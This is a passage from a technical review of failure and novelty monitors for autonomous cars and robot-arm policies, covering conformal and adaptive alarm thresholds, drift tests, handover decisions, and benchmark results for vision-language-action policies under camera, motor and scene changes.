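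Distribution shift breaks the assumption, because a drive with a slipped camera no longer comes from the same distribution as the 60 earlier ones. Suppose the scores of safe drives follow a normal distribution and the threshold is at its 90th percentile. A shift that raises these scores by one standard deviation increases the false-alarm rate from 10 to 39 per cent, while a shift that lowers them by the same amount reduces it to about 1 per cent. Engineers may want a novelty monitor to raise more alarms after a change, but in a failure monitor these extra alarms are a nuisance because the drives are still safe.

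Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe an earlier remedy from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). It gives more weight to calibration examples that are more likely under the new conditions. To use it, engineers must know, or estimate very accurately, how much more likely each example has become. The remedy also applies only to covariate shift, so it does not cover a turned camera.

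Even when exchangeability holds, a limit on false alarms gives no information about how many failures a monitor misses. If a monitor outputs random numbers, conformal calibration still keeps its false alarms to about 10 per cent of safe drives, but the monitor also flags only about 10 per cent of failing drives and misses the rest.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) calibrates on unsafe cases instead. This keeps the miss rate below a chosen ε and needs as few as 1/ε unsafe examples. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the lowest miss rate that N unsafe trajectories can enforce is 1/(N + 1), or 3.8 per cent for 25 trajectories. The random monitor can also meet this target by raising an alarm on about 96 per cent of drives. Calibrating on unsafe cases also assumes that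 future failures will resemble past ones.

### A threshold that adapts

Gibbs and Candès do without exchangeability by correcting the alarm level after each outcome. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, analyse a version that moves the threshold directly. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, use it in a failure monitor for robot arms and update the threshold τ only after successful episodes, since only those can produce a false alarm. With scores between 0 and 1, the rule for the car is

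new τ = τ + η (A − α)

where A is 1 if the safe drive raised an alarm and 0 if it did not, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and each quiet safe drive lowers it by 0.005.

The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these steps. Over N safe drives, the threshold's total movement is η times the difference between the number of false alarms and αN. The threshold cannot move far. Once it is above 1, no score can exceed it, so it falls, and once it is below 0, every drive raises an alarm, so it rises. Its total movement is therefore at most 1 + η, and dividing by ηN gives

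|false-alarm rate − α| ≤ (1 + η) / (ηN)

With η = 0.05, the bound is 21/N. After 1,000 safe drives, the overall false-alarm rate must be within 2.1 percentage points of the 10 per cent target, no matter how conditions have changed. After 100 drives, the margin is 21 points, which is too wide to be useful.

The bound covers only the average since the start, so it can hold over a good year that includes a bad month. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that, with a constant step size and unlimited time, the threshold keeps returning to levels at which every safe drive raises an alarm and to levels at which none can, even when conditions never change. Shrinking the steps at a suitable rate avoids this and lets the threshold settle at the right level in stable conditions, but it also slows the response to a later shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues' analysis therefore allows engineers to enlarge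 the step again when they suspect a shift. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) offers bounds over shorter periods without requiring engineers to know the size of the shift in advance.

Jadhav and colleagues stress that the long-run bound does not guarantee detection. Moving the threshold does not change the order of the scores, so if a shift leaves failing episodes scoring no higher than safe ones, no threshold can separate them. The rule also requires someone to determine after each drive whether it was safe. If the driver takes over when the alarm sounds, nobody can tell whether the policy would have failed or the alarm was false.

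An adaptive threshold can also hide slow drift. If a slipping camera gradually raises the scores of safe drives, the threshold rises with them and the alarm rate stays near 10 per cent. Engineers should therefore record the threshold and treat a steady rise as a warning.

### Accumulating evidence of slow drift

A single-reading alarm discards everything that came before. That suits a sudden failure, but gradual wear may never produce one extreme reading. The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations instead. Let x be a drive's average lane offset, measured from its usual value in standard deviations. After each drive the test updates a running total C:

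new C = max(0, C + x − 0.5)

The monitor raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. In normal operation x averages 0, so the subtraction keeps bringing C back to zero. If wear raises the average of x to 1, C grows by about 0.5 per drive.

The table compares this test with an alarm that goes off when any single reading is above 3.07. The entries are averages for independent readings that follow a bell curve.

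| Alarm | Drives between false alarms | Drives to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Drives to detect a shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 3.07 | 940 | 52 | 1.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 340 | 8 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 940 | 10 | 2.0 |

At the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM detects the small shift five times faster, while the single-reading alarm is slightly faster for the large one. Raising h from 4 to 5 adds about two drives of delay and nearly triples the time between false alarms. In the earlier lane-keeping model, losing a quarter of the steering gain moved the car by 11 cm. If averages normally vary by about that much from drive to drive, this wear is a shift of one standard deviation, and CUSUM would detect it in about ten drives.

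CUSUM in this form watches one quantity in one direction. A *kernel two-sample test* compares a recent batch of readings with a reference batch and can detect changes in spread or shape as well. It uses a similarity function k(x, y), which is near 1 for almost identical readings and near 0 for very different ones. With x and x′ from the reference batch and y and y′ from the recent one, it computes

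average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The result is close to zero when the batches come from the same distribution and grows as they diverge. The test detects the stuck sensor, which the two-sided monitor missed, because the sensor's recent readings are so alike. But it has to wait for enough recent readings to fill a batch. In one of Jadhav and colleagues' simulations, such a test typically fired 17 episodes late. It also responds to harmless changes, so it cannot replace a failure monitor.

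### When danger is rare

Suppose one minute of driving in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95 per cent of dangerous minutes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. In 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours), it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 100 false ones, or about 105 false alarms for every true one, even though both error rates seem low.

Detecting more of the dangerous minutes would hardly help, since catching all of them would still leave 100 false alarms for every true one. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 safe minutes. Conformal calibration on n safe minutes cannot guarantee a rate below 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing this one would take at least 175 hours of safe driving in unchanged conditions. In practice it would take more, because neighbouring minutes are not independent.

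### When to hand over

A false alarm may still be worth acting on if the response is cheap and safe. Let p be the probability that the policy will crash if it continues, r the probability that the person will crash after taking over, L the cost of a crash and c the cost of the handover itself, such as the interruption. Continuing has an expected cost of pL, and handing over costs c + rL. Handing over is therefore better only if

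p > r + c/L

With a crash cost of 10,000, a handover cost of 5 and a human crash risk of 0.001, the threshold is 0.001 + 5/10,000 = 0.0015. A rule that assumed the human never crashes would set the threshold at 0.0005. If the policy's crash risk were 0.001, that rule would trigger a handover to a person who is no safer than the policy, which adds the handover cost without reducing the risk.

Applying the rule requires the probability of a crash, which a novelty score does not provide. In the example with rare danger, a minute that triggers an alarm has a 0.94 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the policy crashes in half of all dangerous minutes and never in safe ones, the probability of a crash after an alarm is 0.0047. Continuing then has an expected loss of 47, against 15 for handing over, so the car should hand over even though 99 per cent of its alarms are false. If the policy crashes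 in fewer than about 16 per cent of dangerous minutes, it should keep driving after an alarm.

The result is just as sensitive to the person's performance. If an abrupt request raises the human crash risk r to 0.005, the expected loss from handing over is 55, which is higher than for continuing. The relevant r is the risk in the moments after that particular alarm, which may be far higher than an attentive driver's average.

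## Experiments that change the sensors, actuators or surroundings of a trained policy

Whether a car should hand control to a human after an alarm depends on how likely its policy is to fail in the changed conditions. This probability can't be read off from theory, so experimenters estimate it by changing one aspect of a trained policy's sensors, actuators or surroundings and counting how many tasks the policy still completes. Most of them use simulated robot arms, because in simulation they can turn a camera by exactly ten degrees and repeat a task thousands of times without damaging equipment.

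Comparisons are clearest between matched pairs of episodes that differ only in the change being tested. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test on simulated household tasks, a policy succeeded in 59 of 80 episodes under normal lighting and in 57 under the strongest lighting change, with 10 successes becoming failures and 8 failures becoming successes. Rotating the camera by a moderate amount turned 21 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes. Small changes can alter the outcome of borderline episodes in either direction, so a gap of a few points between two success rates is weak evidence.

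### Cameras, lighting and instructions

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many VLA policies complete more than 90 per cent of them. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy could pass by memorising movements, because the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to see. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ten policies on the same tasks under seven kinds of change. The table gives the average success rate of all ten policies, in per cent, and the individual rates of two widely used open ones.

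| Change | Average of ten | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 97 | 94 |
| External camera moved or turned | 28 | 60 | 16 |
| Arm starts in a different pose | 31 | 37 | 7 |
| Image noise or blur | 51 | 77 | 79 |
| Objects added or moved | 61 | 77 | 70 |
| Lighting | 61 | 86 | 80 |
| Instruction reworded | 65 | 82 | 61 |
| Background textures | 68 | 92 | 79 |

The camera changes reduce performance most, probably because a new viewpoint, unlike new lighting, changes the correct movement for a given image. However, many of these changes are much larger than a knock to the camera mount would cause. Some double the camera's distance or move it up to 75° around the scene, and only the orientation changes, of 2° to 10°, are similar to what a slipped mount would produce.

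Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, moved the wrist camera on a real, low-cost SO-101 arm 2 cm to the left. With the policy π0.5, the successor to π0, successes at folding a towel fell from 15 out of 15 to 6, and successes at putting all the blocks in a box fell from 7 out of 15 to 0. Switching off the lights around the workspace did less harm, reducing successes to 11 on the towel and 2 on the blocks. An older policy, ACT, was affected more by the lights on the towel task, falling from 9 successes to 6 with the camera moved and to 1 with the lights off. Huang and colleagues also added random errors of about 5° to the arm's joint calibration. In the attempts they watched, the arm no longer lined up with the objects under π0.5 and completed no tasks, though they ran too few trials to give a rate.

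The wrist camera also affects how to read the table, because Fei and colleagues moved only the external camera, leaving policies with a second camera on the wrist one undisturbed view. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT scored 60 per cent with the wrist view and 17 per cent without it. In *RoboLab*'s (2026) simulated tests, policies tolerated shifts of the external camera but often needed the wrist camera close to its usual position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) masks the wrist view in both training and testing to isolate the effect of the external camera, so its scores are not comparable with ordinary LIBERO-Plus results.

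A camera can also go dark or deliver its images late. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) includes 200 trials on a real Franka arm, ten for each combination of policy, task and condition. With the external camera blacked out, π0.5 went from ten successes to none when picking up and placing an object, and from ten to one when sliding an object across the table. When the external images arrived one planning cycle late, it succeeded twice at picking and placing and ten times at the shorter sliding task. Ten trials give only a rough success rate, but a fall from ten to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

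Newer policies have closed some of these gaps more than others. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96 per cent when the arm starts in a different pose and 88 per cent over all of LIBERO-Plus, but only 61 per cent under camera changes. The six open models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) averaged 58 per cent under camera changes. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, a policy that scored 88 per cent under image noise, the best of fourteen, but only 10 per cent with the camera moved. That policy's overall score is a poor guide to how it would perform with a loose camera mount.

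Rewording the instruction seems to do little damage, but this may be because policies make little use of it. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one of the four groups of tasks. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero, and it often carried out the original task. However, extra words can do serious damage. In *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), adding a single irrelevant clause to the instruction left OpenVLA-OFT and one other policy with less than 2 per cent of their normal successes, while five others kept 60 per cent or more.

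Chen and colleagues tested seven policies under 22 kinds of change, each at three strengths. Hiding 10 to 40 per cent of the image did the most harm, leaving an average of 33 per cent of normal successes. Errors of a few centimetres and degrees in the arm's reading of its own hand position left 39 per cent. Such rankings depend on the strengths the researchers chose. For example, π0.5 kept 67 per cent of its successes under mild motion blur, 36 per cent under medium blur and 0.5 per cent under strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, stayed near 68 per cent at all three strengths.

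### Weak, hot and delayed motors

Delaying commands reduced success more than dropping them. When Chen and colleagues delayed every command by one, three or five steps, the policies kept 48 per cent of their normal successes on average. When they dropped 5, 10 or 20 per cent of commands at random, the policies kept 70 per cent. A likely explanation is that after a dropped command, new observations soon show that the arm has fallen short and the policy repeats the movement, whereas under a constant delay every command is based on an out-of-date observation.

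The effect of a weak motor depends heavily on which joint it drives. In *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* (2026), a policy's success rate fell from 97.5 per cent to 45 per cent when the simulated shoulder joint had a weakness of 0.3, and to zero at weaknesses above 0.7. Weakening another joint, further along the arm, made no difference at any level tested. A gripper closing on the rim of a bowl has less room for error than the lane-keeping car, which could lose a quarter of its steering gain and stay well inside its lane.

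Some faults make a task impossible for any policy, as when a locked joint leaves the object out of reach. To separate this from poor control, *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) also tests extra joint friction, which leaves every position reachable. Success still fell as friction rose, because the policy's commands no longer produced the same movements as in training.

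Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, induced a fault in a real SO-101 arm by running it under load until its motors were hot. The policy lifted an object in all 20 attempts with cool motors, in 15 with the shoulder above 50°C, and in 14 with the wrist that hot as well. In simulation, heat reduced success more on tasks that needed precision. The same heat setting lowered one type of policy's success rate from 99 to 59 per cent at lifting a cube, but from 65 to 9 per cent at fitting a square nut over a peg.

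Legged robots can also fall over, and researchers often test them with motors that fail outright. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) covers sudden loss of power in a joint of Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. The simulated robot walked on uneven terrain, but the real one walked only on flat ground. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) includes the more extreme case of a robot that has lost both hind legs and must drag its body. Both papers train policies specifically for these failures, so their results show little about how a policy without that training would behave.

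Simulators can model a partly weakened motor in two ways. Some multiply every command by a fraction, like the actuator gain in the lane-keeping model. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) instead lowers the motor's maximum torque. A car with the first fault would run a little wide everywhere. A car with the second would drive normally until a sharp bend required more torque than the motor could deliver, so a test route with only gentle bends would not reveal the fault.

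Jadhav and colleagues imitated worn finger pads by lowering the friction of a simulated gripper's fingers. The wear does not show in the camera image, so the first visible sign may be an object slipping.

### Injected wear and real wear

In most of these experiments, the fault starts at full strength and stays constant throughout an episode. Real wear builds up over weeks or months, and may be milder or more severe than the simulated fault. Sagar and Senanayake, for example, describe their curves linking heat, current and voltage to lost performance as controlled test conditions rather than a calibrated model of any particular robot.

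Testing a fault at several levels of severity is useful because the loss of performance may not be proportional to the severity. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) uses five levels for aged joints, heavy loads and heat. Under a heavy load, the success rate of a version of π0.5 designed to compensate for such errors fell from 84 per cent at the mildest level to 57 per cent at the most severe. Under one type of heat-related friction, it fell only from 65 to 60 per cent, so nearly all of the shortfall was already present at the mildest level.

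Evidence on wear from ordinary use is mixed. *AutoEval* (2025) compares tests of the same policies on real arms two months apart, with 50 attempts at each task. Success rates changed by no more than 6 percentage points, and the arms showed little wear. But these arms had limits on joint force and rested for 20 minutes every six hours to let the motors cool. By contrast, Sagar and Senanayake report that the developers of OpenVLA-OFT saw a two-armed robot's success drop sharply within weeks and blamed wear in a few joints. How soon wear makes a policy's training data out of date may therefore depend a good deal on how people treat the robot.

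### Changes in the surroundings

Moving the objects is a much harder test than changing the room's appearance. Zhou and colleagues found that π0 and OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT, failed every time once the target was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual place. The more capable π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4 units. When the researchers removed the target, the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper.

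*LIBERO-VPro* tested π0.5 in simulation, where it normally succeeded in 97 per cent of episodes. It still succeeded in 93 per cent when the target was hidden in the images for part or all of the task. When the target was fully visible but had been moved aside, with another object in its usual place, success fell to 22 per cent. The policy apparently relied more on the target's usual position than on seeing it. On a real Franka arm, the same swap reduced π0.5's successes from ten in ten to one on the first task and none on the second.

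A change can also add a step to the task. If a container that is normally open is closed, the arm has to open it first. In *LIBERO-VPro*'s simulations, this lowered π0.5's success rate to 65 per cent, and placing the object in an unfamiliar pose lowered it to 30 per cent.

Other changes were milder. In Chen and colleagues' tests, policies succeeded 78 per cent as often as normal with irrelevant objects on the table, and 70 per cent as often when the objects' mass and friction varied by up to a factor of two in either direction. *Juno* (2026) reports that a real arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts against an unfamiliar background.

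None of these experiments involved a car, so they do not indicate how often a driving policy would fail. The arm results do suggest testing blocked and displaced cameras before dim light. A car that brakes too late on ice cannot try again, as an arm that misses a bowl often can. Driving simulators allow tests closer to real driving, such as CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar road scenes for testing both policies and monitors. The results still depend on how well the simulator reproduces rain on a lens or a tyre on snow.

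### Two changes at once

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials for each condition. If two changes acted independently, the shares of success they leave would multiply: one that leaves 60 per cent and another that leaves 50 per cent would together leave 30 per cent. For changes i and j, they measured the departure from this rule as

Δ = P(i and j | success) − P(i | success) × P(j | success)

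where the successes come from equal numbers of trials with neither change, with each alone and with both. Δ is zero when the effects multiply. If the pair in the example left only 20 per cent, Δ would be −0.019. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so the pairs did more damage than their separate effects predict. The lane-keeping model behaved similarly, leaving the lane only when a turned camera and worn steering coincided.

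The real-arm results in *Juno* seem to contradict this. The arm succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts with a new background, 14 when the working height also changed, and 14 when the object was new as well. But 14 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 46 to 88 per cent, so a substantial further drop in the success rate could have gone unnoticed. The changes may also have been too mild to interact.

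### Domain randomisation

One way to prepare a policy for such changes is to put them into its training. In *domain randomisation*, engineers proceed as follows:

1. They list the properties that may change, such as camera angle, friction and motor strength, and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of each simulated episode, the simulator draws a random value for every property.
3. A single policy trains on all the episodes, either by trial and error or by copying demonstrations that succeed in them.
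4. The finished policy goes to work without being told which values now apply.

Fei and colleagues built a training set of more than 20,000 successful simulated episodes under varied conditions and used it to train OpenVLA-OFT further. Success under camera changes rose from 56 to 93 per cent, and the overall score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68 to 80 per cent. Success under changes to the arm's starting pose rose only from 22 to 30 per cent. They generated the training variations with the automated system they had built for the benchmark, so the 93 per cent applies to the kinds of camera position that system produces. It does not establish how the policy would cope with kinds of change the system does not generate.

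Even within the chosen range, a single policy for every machine has to be a compromise. If the lane-keeping car has a delay of half a second between image and steering, the correction that reaches the wheels at each step must be between 2 and about 14 per cent of the offset. A weaker correction lets the car drift away, and a stronger one makes it swing more and more widely from side to side. The original policy commands 10 per cent, which leaves a worn car with half the steering gain 0.67 m from the lane centre. Doubling the command would correct this but make a new car swing out of its lane. Commanding 12 per cent keeps both cars stable and reduces the worn car's offset to 0.50 m, but a policy that adjusted its commands to each car's steering gain could do better.

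### Online adaptation

A policy can estimate its gain by comparing what it commanded with what happened. If the car repeatedly turns half as far as expected, the gain is about 0.5, and doubling the commands restores the original behaviour. *Rapid Motor Adaptation* (RMA), a 2021 method for legged robots, applies this idea to many hidden conditions at once. As Sagar and Senanayake describe it, the policy first trains in simulation with privileged information about its environment. A second network then learns to estimate that information, which isn't available on a real robot, from the robot's recent movements.

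Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, use a more specific version that estimates the strength of each joint:

1. In simulation, each joint gets a health value between 0, for a dead motor, and 1, for a sound one. The simulator multiplies the joint's commands by that value.
2. An estimator network receives the last ten observations and actions along with the current observation, and outputs a health value for every joint. Training reduces the squared difference between these estimates and the true values.
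3. The policy receives the current observation and the estimated health values, and learns by trial and error to shift work from weak joints to sound ones.
4. In deployment, the true values are unavailable and the policy relies on the estimates.

They compared this method with a policy trained only on sound joints and with one trained on weakened joints without health estimates, which amounts to domain randomisation. The table gives average scores in simulation over many combinations of weakened joints. For the walking robots, the score is the total reward per episode, so it is comparable only within a row.

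| Robot and task | Trained on sound joints | Trained on weakened joints | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 (four legs), flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Go2, rough ground | 18.0 | 20.5 | 27.9 |
| Cassie (two legs), flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda arm, stacking cubes | 12% | 11% | 27% |
| Panda arm, opening a drawer or cabinet | 60% | 65% | 73% |

Training with weak joints helped a little on most tasks, and giving the policy information about which joints were weak helped much more. However, the test faults took the same form as the training faults: each multiplied a command by a health value that normally stayed fixed for the episode. An estimator trained only on weak joints cannot report a slipped camera, and may well attribute the resulting mismatch to a sound joint. Estimation also requires movement. A car driving straight along the middle of its lane makes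 few steering corrections, so its motion gives little information about its steering.

Estimating a joint's health cannot restore its lost strength. If a joint is at half health, a policy can get the effect of a 0.4 command by issuing 0.8, but getting the effect of a 0.8 command would require 1.6, and the maximum is 1. Adaptation can also make performance worse. *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* reports that giving a policy health values brought considerable gains on the critical joints but some losses on joints whose weakness the original policy already tolerated.

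Sagar and Senanayake avoid part of the estimation problem by measuring the motors directly. Their method reads temperature, current and voltage, and a small network adjusts each command before it reaches the arm, without changing the policy. On the SO-101 arm, it raised successes from 15 to 17 out of 20 with a hot shoulder, and from 14 to 17 when the wrist was hot too. Chance could explain gains this small. In simulation, it raised one policy's average success under seven kinds of motor stress by 18 percentage points, while their RMA-style alternative lowered it by 4. RMA was developed for walking, which may partly explain the drop, and a different implementation might do better. They also report no gain from domain randomisation, but those figures are identical to the ones for ordinary further training, so they may not be a separate measurement.

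They then tested their method on a form of fault absent from its training. The network had been trained on motors whose performance falls linearly as stress rises, and the test motors followed eight other sets of curves. Average success rose from 25.6 per cent without correction to 31.8 per cent with it, a much smaller gain than before, although on a different mix of tasks. The 95 per cent interval for the gain ran from −0.1 to 11.2 points, so it just includes zero. A version trained on 64 random sets of curves, which should have coped better with unfamiliar ones, reached only 28.7 per cent.

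## Experiments with monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs

If a policy cannot adapt to a change, engineers need at least a warning. They have built monitors for unfamiliar inputs for almost as long as neural networks have steered vehicles.

### ALVINN and its copy of the road

Pomerleau (1989) described in *ALVINN* a small neural network that took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction a vehicle should travel to follow the road. Its first training images were simulated. Pomerleau later reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could learn to drive a converted Chevrolet van from less than five minutes of a person's driving.

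A network with so little training soon meets unfamiliar roads. Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (1993), therefore trained it to do a second task alongside steering, which was to output a copy of its own input image. The image had 30 by 32 pixels, and all its information had to pass through a much smaller layer of hidden units. That layer could represent only features that recurred in training, such as the position of the road edges. On a road with a different number of lanes, those features fitted badly and the copy was poor. Pomerleau scored the copy R against the image I by their correlation:

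ρ = (mean of I × R − mean of I × mean of R) / (σ_I × σ_R)

where the means run over all pixels and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values. The reconstruction error is 1 − ρ. Differences in overall brightness or contrast between the image and its copy do not affect it, which was useful because these varied even on familiar roads.

Pomerleau tested the score on a quarter of a mile of road that began as a single-lane path and became a two-lane street. The reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error, which was measured against a person's steering. That is impressive, but the test covered one short drive with one large change in the road, so any score that was low on the path and high on the street would have correlated well with the steering error.

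The van used the score to adjust its speed, driving more slowly when the copy was poor. A sharp rise in the score near a junction marked on its map also helped it estimate its position. It ran several networks at once, each trained on a different type of road, and followed the one with the best copy. This let it drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour.

Pomerleau attributed the method's success to the network's few hidden units and narrow training. A larger network with more varied training might accurately reproduce an image of an unfamiliar road.

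### Autoencoders

Later monitors moved the copying into a separate network, an *autoencoder*, which leaves the driving policy unchanged. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built one called SelfOracle for lane-keeping cars:

1. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Engineers train both on images from normal driving.
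2. On the road, the score for an image x with copy x′ is the average of (x − x′)² over all pixels and colours.
3. The monitor averages the scores of the last few images, so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm.
4. Engineers fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the scores from normal driving. They set the threshold where the chosen share of the curve, such as 1 per cent, lies above it.

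For one of the autoencoders, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038 and a 1 per cent threshold of about 0.065. Unlike conformal calibration, this method depends on the curve fitting the scores well in the upper tail.

Stocco and colleagues ran 72 simulated drives, testing three steering networks on three tracks in eight conditions. One condition was sunny weather, as in the training data, and the others were darkness, rain, snow, fog and combinations of these. They report that SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of crashes and road departures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in normal conditions.

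The result depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. For DAVE-2, a steering network developed by Nvidia, and a false-alarm target of 5 per cent, the best type missed 47 of 196 failures while another missed 190. The weaker monitor may have missed so many because it reconstructed rain and fog almost as accurately as sunshine. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns more generally that a sufficiently flexible autoencoder can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs with little error, and that its score is not a probability that something is wrong. An autoencoder with too tight a bottleneck, however, reconstructs even familiar roads poorly.

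### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The features are numbers that a neural network computes from the image, which engineers collect into a vector z. From the training images they calculate the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* is

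D = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Suppose that a lane-keeping car has just two features, the positions of the left and right lane lines in the image. Measure each from its average in standard deviations, with positive values to the right. Both lines shift together whenever the car moves within its lane, so suppose that their correlation is 0.9. Then

D² = (z₁² + z₂² − 1.8 z₁z₂) / 0.19

If the car is off-centre and both lines are two standard deviations to the right, D² = 0.8/0.19 = 4.2 and D is about 2.1. If the lane is wide, with the left line two standard deviations to the left and the right line two to the right, D² = 15.2/0.19 = 80 and D is about 8.9. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the average, but the familiar images include many from an off-centre car and hardly any of such a wide lane. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, 1 per cent of familiar images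 have a D above 3.03, and a monitor with that threshold flags the wide lane but accepts the off-centre car.

It also accepts images from a camera that has turned slightly left, which moves both lines to the right. Worn steering that leaves the car left of centre has the same effect.

The Gaussian (bell-shaped) assumption can cause problems, and *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists it as a basic premise of the method. For example, a brightness feature might cluster around +5 by day and −5 by night, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. A single Gaussian fitted to both clusters would be centred at 0, so it would score dusk images, with values near 0, as the most familiar even though the data contain no images like them. A mixture of two Gaussians avoids this mistake because 0 is five standard deviations from either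 centre.

Storing training examples avoids assuming any particular shape. The monitor's score is then the distance to the nearest stored image, much as in the procedure from Garov and Chaudhuri's proof. Searching through every training image would be slow, so engineers can thin them out first:

1. Store one training image, chosen at random.
2. Discard every other image that lies within a distance d of it.
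3. Choose another from the images that remain, and repeat until none are left.

Every training image then lies within d of a stored one. The nearest stored image also helps explain an alarm. If a horse on the road sets off the monitor and the closest match is an empty lane, an engineer can see what the training data lack.

Comparing raw pixels is rarely a good way to measure the distance between images. Moving the car half a metre changes most of the pixels, while a small grey box on a grey road changes very few. DeepRoad, which Stocco and colleagues compared with SelfOracle, takes features from a network trained on everyday photographs and measures their distance to those of stored training images. It performed about half as well as SelfOracle on a combined measure of missed failures and false alarms. But Stocco and colleagues had to write their own version of DeepRoad, and the method reduces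 each image to only three numbers, which may discard too much information. On driving images more generally, distances in good features have tended to be steadier than reconstruction error across kinds of disturbance.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained for the same task on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The networks tend to give similar outputs where training data are plentiful, because the data determine the answer, and their outputs may diverge elsewhere. The score is the variance of these outputs. Suppose five steering networks output 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 degrees on a sunny road, which gives an average of 2.0 and a variance of 0.02. In fog they output −4, 1, 2, 3 and 8 degrees. The average is still 2.0, but the variance rises to 14.8.

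*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ensembles with SelfOracle on 265 failures of simulated cars. Some failures happened in bad weather or darkness, and others happened in sunshine because the researchers used a steering network with defects in its training. The table averages results for alarms one, two and three seconds before the car left the road.

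| Cause of failure | Autoencoder: failures caught | Autoencoder: alarms that were right | Ten networks: failures caught | Ten networks: alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 95% | 72% | 100% | 42% |
| Milder weather | 84% | 44% | 92% | 96% |
| Defective policy in sunshine | 57% | 65% | 95% | 100% |

In severe weather, the ensemble of ten networks raised many more false alarms than the autoencoder, while an ensemble of fifty raised none. Grewal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ensembles are better in all conditions. The comparison uses each monitor's best threshold, which engineers could not know in advance. The paper is also inconsistent about whether it counted false alarms in sunshine or in bad weather, so the figures for correct alarms are hard to interpret.

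In the last row, the networks in the ensemble probably disagreed because the car was already in an unusual position, near the edge of the road. These networks were sound and scored images recorded while a defective network drove, so the result does not necessarily show that an ensemble can detect a bad policy from ordinary images. The timing fits this explanation, because both monitors caught fewer of these failures further ahead. The ten networks caught all of them one second ahead but 87 per cent three seconds ahead, while the autoencoder's share fell from 82 to 41 per cent.

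Ten networks can run quickly if they are small. Grewal and colleagues measured less than 5 milliseconds per image for all ten, compared with about 13 for the autoencoder. They also tried *Monte Carlo dropout*, a substitute that needs only one network. It processes each image many times with different units switched off at random and measures how much the outputs vary. This method caught 92 per cent of failures overall, but only 37 per cent of its alarms were correct.

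An ensemble can also be wrong unanimously. With a turned camera, for example, all the networks may agree on the same wrong steering command.

### Robust imitative planning

Disagreement can also influence the choice of action. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced a method called *robust imitative planning*. Each model in an ensemble estimates log q(y), a score for how likely an expert driver would be to follow path y in the current scene. The planner takes the worst score that any model gives each path and picks the path whose worst score is highest:

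chosen path = the y that maximises min over k of log q_k(y)

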